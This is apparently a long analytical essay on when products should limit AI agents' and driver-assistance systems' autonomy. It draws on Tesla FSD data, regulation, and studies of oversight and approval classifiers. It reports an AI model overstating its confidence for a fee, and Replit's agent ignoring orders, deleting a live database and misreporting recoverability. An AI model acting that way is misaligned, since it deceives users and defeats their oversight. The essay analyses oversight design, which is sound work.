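Caro-Burnett suggests giving an AI credit for handing work back when a person would do it better. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study the opposite incentive, in which an agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if the agent fails.

In the experiment, a completed task is worth 1.00 to the user. Users can do it themselves at a cost of 0.50 or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent knows whether the task is easy (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and reports one of those figures, truthfully or not. On average, delegating an easy task leaves the user 0.25 better off than doing it themselves, while delegating a hard one leaves them 0.45 worse off. If the agent reports 85% for a hard task and the user delegates it, the expected loss cancels the gain from nearly two easy tasks. The game lasts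 two rounds, and users learn how well the agent performs only if they delegate.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game. If users believed every report, they would blame failures on bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty. Reputation restrains the agent only if it could lose the next job by failing, so when users trust it enough to forgive a failure, its best strategy is to claim high confidence every time.

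The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Although they told it its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When it had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions, the incentive doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were correct 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time in it.

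The researchers calculate that a user who believed the reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how often the model bluffs would recover only 29% of that loss. The rest is lost because users can no longer tell from a high report whether a task is easy or hard. Telling users to be sceptical would therefore fix only a small part of the problem.

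The prompt told the model that it was "strategic" and should maximise its own payoff, so the experiment doesn't show that coding agents exaggerate in ordinary use. It also tested only one model and used a formula in place of a real user. But a company can create a similar incentive without paying its agent a fee. Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, which is common, can already make models manipulative or sycophantic.

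### What Tesla sells

Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD. Stumpf estimates that about 875,000 monthly subscribers bring in $1.04 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Tesla's revenue but substantial next to its operating profit, which was $718 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 56% from a year earlier. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla partly credits FSD subscriptions for a higher profit margin on its cars.

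Chief executive Elon Musk also has a personal stake. The goals attached to his $1 trillion pay package include 10 million active FSD subscriptions, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025). That is almost six times as many as Tesla had at the end of September 2026.

Tesla doesn't earn more when someone who pays a flat fee drives more miles with FSD, so it has to persuade drivers that FSD is worth buying and keeping. Rogelberg reports that Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was close to letting people text and drive, which he called "kind of the killer [application]". When an X user asked on 4 December whether drivers could text with the latest version of FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

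Texting while driving was illegal almost everywhere in the United States, and Tesla's Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Musk's remarks also show why partial driving automation creates an awkward incentive. Its safety depends on the driver's attention, but much of its appeal to customers is the prospect of turning some of that attention to other things. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Fortune that encouraging drivers to do other things would invalidate the technology's safety assessments because it changes the driver's role.

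Musk had supported less monitoring before. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) describes an exchange in which he agreed that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't get steering-wheel alerts. The Volvo trials give a reason to doubt that idea, because drivers in two of the three groups became more distracted with experience.

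In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, questioned Tesla by email about a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers. Topka raised concerns including "encouragement of driver overreliance" and cited two public statements from that August that promised less need for driver attention and fewer "nags" (attention warnings).

In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026), a reviewer using FSD's Standard mode scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 1.3 miles. The limit under the UN regulation is 5 seconds, although that rule doesn't apply in the United States. The monitoring was stricter in FSD's faster modes, and in June Tesla announced better tracking of drivers' eyes. These were informal tests by one reviewer, but they suggest that by mid-2026 a driver could look away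 for a long time without a warning.

Tesla says the driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising. In its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its case for approval in Europe, the company adds that the car warns inattentive drivers and eventually stops if they don't respond. It also asks for an exemption that would let FSD start manoeuvres such as lane changes even when the monitoring system has found the driver disengaged.

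To support that request, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came in the 7 seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. But if a driver can use a phone for 80 seconds without a warning, a low warning rate is weak evidence of attention. Tesla also found that more than 90% of drivers in its European engineering cars made at least one relevant check before changing lanes, and concluded that FSD "does not induce complacency". Those cars were part of Tesla's test programme, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Neither figure shows how ordinary owners behave after a year with FSD.

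### Tesla's safety figures and the Senate letter

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). By November the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, according to a critic's blog post (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). FSD's advantage was smaller when Tesla compared it with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, at 40% to 69% fewer major collisions depending on the type of road.

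On 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they drew on a Reuters investigation and raised four main objections. Some of these objections don't apply when Teslas are compared only with other Teslas.

| Senators' objection | Does comparing Teslas with Teslas answer it? |
|---|---|
| Tesla counts its own airbag crashes but uses a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, for everyone else | Yes |
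| Teslas are newer than the average car and have more safety features | Mostly |
| Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if FSD was on within the last 5 seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 | No |
| A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it | Only if this happens equally often with and without FSD |

The third objection could matter a lot. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla's method counts it as a manual-driving crash, which improves FSD's record and worsens manual driving's.

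Tesla defends the towed-vehicle data as the closest federal match for its own major collisions, but acknowledges that its estimate of the US average has limitations. It considers the comparison between its own cars the most valid. However, Tesla doesn't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and it accepts that the results don't prove FSD caused the difference.

Drivers also help keep FSD's collision rate low, and Tesla lists their ability to take over among the reasons for it. Someone who stops watching the road because they think the rate measures the car alone loses some of the protection that keeps the rate low.

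The senators called the gap between what sellers and buyers know "a classic market failure" and warned that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. That warning is plausible, but they cited no measurements of trust before and after drivers saw the figures.

### What holds sellers back

Public failures can make trust overshoot unprofitable even if sellers rarely pay for ordinary errors. In the payoff example, suppose one missed error in a thousand became news and cost the seller $10,000 in lost business. That averages $10 per missed error, or 20% of the damage, enough for the seller to prefer calibrated trust. A manager who expects to leave before a failure makes the news may still prefer overshoot.

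This restraint works only if people connect the failure with the product. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of them with Autopilot or FSD. These counts aren't adjusted for growth in miles driven. Neither are Motorhead's figures, which show crashes with airbag deployment rising by about 170% in the first nine months of 2026. FSD mileage more than doubled over that time, and a growing share of it was in cities, where driving is harder.

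It can also be difficult to establish who is responsible. After a fatal crash into a Texas house in June 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car reached 73 mph. If so, the crash wasn't an FSD error, and much of the blame would shift to the driver. Either way, the harm fell on a resident who had no say in whether the driver used FSD or how closely the driver supervised it.

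Regulators and courts can also penalize a seller. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) notes that the agency's inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD could lead to a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. A recall that needs only a software update might cost little. It would matter more if it made driver monitoring much stricter, because FSD would then free less of drivers' attention for the same $99 a month. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

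These pressures have not visibly reduced demand. Stumpf reports that in October 2026 Tesla had its largest order backlog in four years, which the company attributed mostly to FSD. Buyers may have been responding to a better product. They may also have known little about the crashes and investigations, in which case Tesla's reputation could still suffer.

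## Ways a product can limit autonomy when trust is too high

A product can't measure trust directly, so it has to infer from the user's behavior that trust is too high. Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't be enough, because the seller may not know how reliable the system is on the task. In practice, most products try to detect when the user has stopped checking the agent's work.

### Signs that a user trusts too much

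Cars mostly monitor driver engagement by tracking the driver's eyes. Under UNECE's regulation on driving assistance, a driver who has looked away can count as engaged again after looking at something relevant to driving for as little as 200 milliseconds. A quick glance every few seconds might keep resetting the inattention timer, so UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

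Monitoring can also fail. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 drivers filmed asleep don't show how often it fails, because nobody counts the drowsy drivers whom an alarm keeps awake. Monitoring can also miss a driver who faces the road for a whole trip while thinking about something else.

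A coding agent can measure how quickly its user answers approval prompts. Two seconds is too short to read a forty-line script, but enough to recognize a command the user has seen a hundred times. A long delay might mean that the user read carefully or stepped away.

The agent can also record how long it has been since the user opened a changed file or ran a test. However, the user may have tested the work in another program, or may be right not to check it. In the earlier bug-fix example, reading the improved agent's fixes takes more time than it saves, so a limit triggered by long gaps would penalise a user who had judged the agent correctly.

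The user's decision to accept or reject a known error is more informative, because the product can compare it with the right answer. But this measures checking rather than trust, since a user may accept a bad change because they trust the agent, are tired, or can't easily see the error.

Asking users to predict the agent's success rate and comparing their answers with an audited sample of its work, as proposed earlier for research, would come closer to measuring overshoot. But few users would put up with that question every day, so this method is better suited to testing the other signals than to deciding when to limit the agent's autonomy.

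### Fixed ceilings and reminders

A fixed limit on an agent's autonomy applies to every user, so the product doesn't have to measure how much each one trusts the agent. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete that database, however much the user trusts the agent. An instruction is a much weaker limit because the agent can ignore it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent ignored repeated orders to limit its changes and deleted a live database. The agent then wrongly told the user that nobody could recover the data.

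Yan and colleagues treat permissions and separate environments as the first defence, and adjustable supervision as a way to handle the remaining risks. That order makes sense for irreversible actions. But a fixed limit on autonomy only reduces the damage from excessive trust without correcting it, and it restricts users with calibrated trust just as much.

Attention reminders respond to the individual user, but people learn to do whatever clears them, as the Autopilot volunteers did when they nudged the wheel without watching the road. Reminders should therefore be hard to clear without checking. For example, a coding agent could ask the user which folder a command will delete instead of asking for a keystroke.

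A lockout gives drivers a reason to heed the reminder, but it may not last long. The UN regulation requires the lockout only until the end of the car's current start or run cycle, so a driver may be able to clear it by switching the car off and on again.

### Permissions that widen with a track record

If a product counts every task without a reported error as a success, then giving the agent more freedom after a run of successes builds the feedback loop into the software.

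Suppose an agent gains wider permissions after 50 tasks in a row without a noticed error. In the running example, the agent makes errors on 10% of tasks, checks catch 80% of errors, and 10% of unchecked errors surface later. At these rates, the agent's chance of passing depends heavily on how often the user checks its work.

| Share of outputs the user checks | Seen error rate | Chance that the agent passes |
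|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 42% |
| None | 1% | 61% |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, but it is about 40 times as likely to gain autonomy from a user who never checks as from one who always checks.

A better rule would count only randomly chosen outputs that someone has examined. If the examiner catches every error, 59 correct outputs in a row are enough to reject an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the examiner catches only 80% of errors, 74 in a row must pass. The count should also restart when the agent moves to a different kind of action, a new version of the model or, as Summer Yue's case shows, a much larger job.

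### Planted errors

Airport security uses planted errors to test its staff. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice with threats they might otherwise rarely see, and gives their employer an estimate of how often they miss one.

A coding agent could do the same with its approval prompts. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed a safe way to do it, but each tester got only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether regular tests make people check better. Dissanayake and colleagues saw an improvement after giving feedback, which is the best hint that regular tests might help, but practice could also explain that improvement.

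One missed test shows little about a user, since even someone who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. Ten tests are much more useful. If a product tightens permissions for anyone who misses at least five of the ten, it will restrict about 3% of users who catch 80% of errors and 83% of those who catch 40%.

If a user misses a planted error, the product should lower its estimate of how well that user checks the agent's work, but not change its estimate of the agent. The product could then require more than that user's approval for dangerous actions. It should also tell the user that the error was planted, or the user may blame the agent and trust it too little.

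### Displays that respond to trust

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tried to correct trust by changing how much information people saw. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings for gunmen in each mission, while a robot advised them to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Light armour is faster on average when the chance of gunmen is below 20%.

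The robot's reports had three levels of detail. At the lowest level, it reported whether gunmen were present and which armour to wear. The next level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed.

Akash and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, which models trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. The system estimates trust from whether the participant follows the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. It also takes into account the robot's current recommendation and whether its previous one was right, then displays the level of detail with the best expected result. The researchers tested three such policies against an aid that didn't adapt, and concluded that adjusting the display can optimise the joint performance of the person and the robot.

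The method assumes that only trust affects whether people follow advice. This assumption can easily fail with coding agents, since a user may approve a command because they read it and agreed with it. Akash and colleagues also cite studies in which more information raised trust. Extra detail would help someone who trusts too much only if it gave them a reason to doubt, such as a danger reading that didn't fit the robot's advice.

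### Shared steering

Some cars let the driver adjust the steering within the lane without turning off the assistance. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan/Infiniti systems stayed on when the driver steered, while those from General Motors and Tesla stopped centring the car in its lane.

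Owners watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. Owners of shared-steering systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would leave their hands off the wheel when the car was passing a pickup with a trailer close to the lane line, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they will then have to switch the system back on. This fits another result, that most owners thought their system stayed on when they steered, even if it didn't. Their answers probably came more from habit than from knowing how the system worked.

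The survey recorded what people said they would do, and people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan. The difference between hands-free and hands-on systems doesn't explain the result, though, because each group included one of each. Shared steering is a promising way to keep people involved because it makes small corrections easy. A coding agent could similarly let its user edit a command and carry on, instead of rejecting it and starting again.

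### Showing the decisions an agent made unasked

An agent can follow every instruction and still make a choice the user would have rejected. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state, and the teacher learns about the out-of-state surcharge on arrival.

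To test whether showing alternatives helps, the researchers gave 48 people results from a data analysis agent. Each participant stated a belief about a question, saw either one analysis or several defensible ones, and then stated their belief again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result. For example, someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and settles on 16 gives that result a weight of 0.6.

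Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28 (a standardised effect of −0.63). They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and reported a higher mental load. They rarely found alternatives by themselves; when asked what they would try next, only six named a specific different variable or statistical model.

The single analysis was always the most extreme one available, which maximized the danger of relying on it. Alternatives would correct less if the agent had chosen a typical analysis.

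*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat that shows decisions while the agent is still working. Short cards in the panel name choices the user never specified. In an example app for planning a shared meal, one card shows the formula the agent chose for how many dishes to prepare.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with it, compared with 35% without it. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat.

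The study was one laboratory session, and five participants said novelty had affected their engagement. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more errors. Another AI model writes the cards, so users could trust them too much and miss whatever the cards leave out.

### Taking control back after a cluster of errors

A product may have reason to limit an agent for a while after an error, because one mistake can lead to another. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later in the session, it reported that a setup step was missing, even though the code it had inspected contained that step.

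They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, and φ is the extra risk that follows an incident. Suppose the background rate is 1 incident per 100 steps, and each incident adds 4 per 100 steps, an increase that halves every ten steps. The rate is 5 right after the first incident and falls to 3 ten steps later. A second incident at that point raises it to 7. The full model has two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can make the other more likely.

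There is evidence that past errors help predict later ones. Yan and colleagues compared models with and without incident history on two collections of agent records, and history improved prediction on both. From AgentLogs, they used 163 coding sessions and tested the models on 78 sessions containing 52 incidents. The other collection, ODCV-Bench, had 9,017 scored decisions and 270 failures.

On ODCV-Bench, log likelihood improved by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0). With about 30 failures per 1,000 decisions, this is roughly equivalent to assigning each failure a 15% higher probability. The gain is modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Errors may also cluster because some stretches of work are harder than others, even if no error causes the next.

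The advice about when to take control assumes that checking weakens the effect of past incidents and that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. These data don't test either assumption. Yan and colleagues trained a policy in a simulation that followed both assumptions. The policy could hand control to the AI or to a person working with AI help, and could choose how much checking the person did.

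Scores combine the quality of the work with costs and risk, and higher scores are better. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control. The policy's behaviour depended heavily on the chosen numbers. With the AI starting in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents had half the standard effect on later ones, and 73.6% of the time when they had one and a half times that effect. A product team would have to measure these effects before using the policy.

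The assumption that incidents are observed promptly is the hardest to reconcile with trust overshoot. The policy tends to restore autonomy after a period without observed incidents, and a user who rarely checks will have many such periods. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection could let incidents accumulate and make sustained supervision more valuable. A simple version of their idea is still reasonable. After a noticed error, a product could require closer checking for the next few tasks and lift the requirement only once someone has examined those tasks.

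### How large a limit has to be

The earlier two-state model gives a rough idea of how strong a limit needs to be. Its user checks every output when they see errors in at least 5% of tasks, and otherwise checks one in ten. A user stuck checking one in ten sees errors in 1.7% of tasks. A product can raise the share of tasks in which the user sees errors by forcing more checks or by bringing more unchecked errors to light.

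If the product forces checks on a share v of outputs, the seen error rate is 0.01 + 0.07v, which reaches 5% when v is about 57%. If the user keeps checking one output in ten, the product instead has to raise r, the chance that an unchecked error surfaces. The condition is

0.10 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9r) = 0.05

which gives an r of about 47%, up from 10%. The table also shows two weaker limits. Its last column assumes that the user judges by the last 100 tasks.

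| What the product does | Seen error rate | Chance per 100 tasks of returning to full checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% | 3% |
| Forces checks on 30% of outputs | 3.1% | 20% |
| Forces checks on 57% of outputs | 5.0% | 56% |
| Forces checks on all outputs, but hurried users catch only 40% of errors | 4.0% | 37% |
| Makes 47% of unchecked errors surface | 5.0% | 56% |

Forcing checks on 30% of outputs still helps, because an unlucky run of errors can take the user over the threshold. It cuts the average wait before this happens from about 3,500 tasks to about 500. Hurried checking is a bigger problem. If users catch only 40% of errors in forced checks, the average rate of errors they see stays below 5% even when the product forces a check on every output.

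Surfacing errors may also take less of the user's time than checking more outputs. At 6 minutes a check, raising the share checked from 10% to 57% adds about 4.7 hours per 100 tasks. With r at 47%, about four errors surface per 100 tasks, and looking into them takes about 25 minutes. If the tests or monitoring software wrongly flag 5% of the correct unchecked outputs, the total rises to about 50 minutes. Surfacing would stop saving time only if they wrongly flagged more than about half of those outputs.

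Someone still has to build the tests, and the tests won't find every error that a careful reader would. Errors also have to surface before they do harm. For a car, an acceptable version might be a report after each trip that shows where the car ran a red light or the driver had to correct it.

Neither method needs to stay on permanently. Once the user checks everything again, the 8% error rate they see is enough to keep them checking. In this model, they return to spot checks after a lucky run, which takes about 1,100 tasks on average to occur, and the product would then have to step in again. All these figures depend on invented values, including the 5% threshold, so a company would need to measure its own users' reactions first.

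### Rules that tie assistance to engagement

The UN regulation already makes some of a car's autonomy depend on the driver's attention. While a warning about inattention is active, the car may not start a manoeuvre that the driver has requested or confirmed. If the monitoring system temporarily can't tell whether the driver is looking away, the car must not steer itself out of its lane. These limits are gentler than a lockout because the car can keep steering and loses only the riskier actions. Manufacturers must also report at least once a year how often their cars began a safe stop because the driver didn't respond. Regulators could use these reports to see whether inattention is growing.

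The rules are also becoming more permissive. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted amendments that were still a draft in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. They cover manoeuvres that the car starts itself on ordinary roads as well as motorways, and they strengthen driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked in January for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the task force replied that each new series adds uses and isn't meant to fix safety deficiencies. The chair invited delegations to send safety data.

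Tesla has asked for exemptions from five kinds of regulatory requirement. Its system would start manoeuvres itself and omit requests to hold the wheel, on highways and other roads, provided it can monitor the driver visually. It would also corner harder than the rules allow, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match the traffic. The fifth exemption would let the car start manoeuvres even if the driver is disengaged. This request matters most here because it would remove the link between the driver's attention and the car's autonomy.

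To support the request, Tesla reports 82% to 99% fewer minor collisions, collision warnings and emergency braking events during lane changes with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This is relevant, but only 2.5% of those lane changes followed a warning about the driver. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, enough for a separate comparison, which would test the request much better.

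The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, authorised Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). The approval is provisional, and RDW stresses that the European version isn't comparable to the American one. The European Transport Safety Council objected that the system appeared to go beyond even the new UN amendments (ETSC, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). In November, RDW approved a change that lowered the system's maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026).

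EU-wide approval needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's support to 12 states. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote could come on 15 December and that the system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of new cars in Europe, uses ratings instead of legal limits. In 2020 it began grading assisted driving by balancing how much the car helps against how well it keeps the driver engaged, so strong assistance can't make up for weak engagement. In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 did very well on emergency backup but scored only 36 out of 100 for driver engagement, and its overall grade was "Moderate". The grades give manufacturers a commercial reason to improve engagement along with assistance, but only if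 buyers pay attention to them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

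Article 14 would do little for the two products considered here. Cars come under separate vehicle approval law, and a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The article doesn't require a provider to measure how often people miss errors, or to reduce a system's autonomy when they do.

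## Whether limiting autonomy is worth its cost

Every limit on autonomy takes some time or output away from users, including those who already supervise well. Whether a limit justifies that loss depends mainly on how much harm it prevents and who would otherwise suffer that harm.

### The case for limits

Users with trust overshoot can't tell from their own experience that they need a limit, because the errors they miss look like successes. Someone who has stopped checking also sees little evidence that would make them start again. In the earlier two-state model, a user who checks one output in ten takes about 3,500 tasks on average to return to full checking.

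Other people also bear some of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model firms that deploy AI agents and decide how much effort to spend on checking them. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking but bears only a fraction ϑ of the harm that checking would prevent. It therefore stops adding effort when

cost of a little more checking = ϑ × harm it would prevent

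A planner who counted everyone's losses would set ϑ, the share of the harm taken into account, to 1. Suppose the cost of each further unit of checking is proportional to the amount already done, while each unit prevents the same amount of harm. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm then does only a tenth of the checking that would be best for everyone.

Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, which would make firms pay for more of the harm while leaving them more choice in how to prevent it than a limit on the product would. But liability does little about errors that nobody notices.

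### The case against limits

Waiting for approval slows work down. An agent that needs an answer in the middle of the night does nothing until its user wakes up. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and more pull requests don't always mean more useful work.

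Users also come to approve frequent prompts out of habit, and some switch them off. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. A stricter limit can therefore protect people less than a looser one. For example, if a set of prompts catches 30% of dangerous commands but 60% of users turn it off, it stops only 12% of those commands. A weaker set that catches 15% would stop more if everyone kept it on.

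Limits can also hold back an agent that deserves more trust. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It noted that Claude Code's longest turns were growing steadily and that its own staff were intervening less often. It also cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

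Anthropic acknowledges that these two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long the agent ran. METR's tests also had no real consequences. An agent that fails half the time can "handle" a task only if someone can easily catch its failures, so the claim may be true for work that is easy to test and false for a change to a live database.

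Even if people give agents too little autonomy on average, some users can still trust them too much. This shortfall in autonomy is therefore a good argument against limits that apply to everyone, but a weaker one against limits on users who have stopped checking the agent's work or on actions that could do serious damage.

Another objection is that competent adults should decide for themselves how closely to supervise a tool. This is persuasive when the user bears all the harm and knows how often the agent fails. A programmer working on a private project may reasonably prefer fixing an occasional mistake to answering prompts all evening. But that doesn't entitle them to risk a colleague's data. And someone who thinks an agent fails 1% of the time, when it fails 10% of the time, has not chosen to accept the higher rate. If the company knows the true rate, telling the user respects their choice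 more than restricting them does.

Companies also influence that choice by setting the default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard. A company could set a more cautious default and let users change it after they take a test with planted errors and see how many they miss.

Anthropic opposes regulations that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the friction from approving every action can be estimated.

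### When human approval pays for itself

Suppose one approval prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous command, and answering a prompt takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time. Suppose also that users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Answering 10,000 prompts then costs $1,000 and stops an average of 0.136 dangerous commands. Requiring approval is worth its cost only if a dangerous command would do more than about $7,400 of damage on average ($1,000/0.136).

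The break-even loss is the cost of a check divided by the chance that the check stops something dangerous. The table shows this loss under different assumptions. The 17% and 5% come from the same experiment, while the costs, the 80% and the shares of dangerous prompts are illustrative.

| What the user does | Dangerous prompts | Cost per check | Share caught | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
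| Glances at every prompt | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | 13.6% | $7,400 |
| Glances, early in a session | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | 17% | $5,900 |
| Glances, after 50 or more prompts | 1 in 10,000 | $0.10 | 5% | $20,000 |
| Reads every prompt carefully | 1 in 10,000 | $1.00 | 80% | $12,500 |
| Reads carefully, but sees only risky actions | 1 in 100 | $1.00 | 80% | $125 |

Better detection lowers the break-even loss only if reviewing commands doesn't take too much longer. If people could catch 80% of dangerous commands for the same 10 cents, approval would be worth its cost when a dangerous command caused more than $1,250 in losses. In the table, careful reading catches about six times as many dangerous commands as glancing but costs ten times as much, so its break-even loss is higher. Asking for approval only for risky actions helps far more than improving detection.

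Limiting an agent's autonomy is more worthwhile when its actions can't be reversed, because the loss is whatever damage remains after the user has repaired what they can. If 99 of every 100 dangerous commands cost the user $20 each, because the files can be restored, and the other one permanently destroys $1 million of data, the average loss is about $10,000. Almost all of that loss comes from the one irreversible command, and it is enough to justify a glance at every prompt.

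A product could therefore ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API (the service that lets other companies' software use its models) appeared irreversible. If the same share were irreversible in this example, the user would answer 80 prompts instead of 10,000 and spend $8 instead of $1,000, while still preventing about $1,360 of expected damage. This assumes the product can recognise irreversible actions. Anthropic's estimate also relied on Claude's judgement.

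The person answering the approval prompts may not count damage that falls on others. A user who bears only a tenth of the damage gains from having to approve commands only if the average total loss exceeds about $74,000. If the loss is between $7,400 and $74,000, the prompts are worth their cost overall, but the user would rather switch them off. The case for a compulsory limit is strongest in this range.

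### Replacing routine approval with automated review

Companies increasingly have a second model approve routine actions instead of the user. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area where most actions need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

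Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. It allows actions that only read information, and edits inside the project, which version control can usually reverse. A classifier reviews most of the rest. Anthropic explains that a fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first stage flagged. The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

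After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval. If the agent has no way to ask a person, the program stops.

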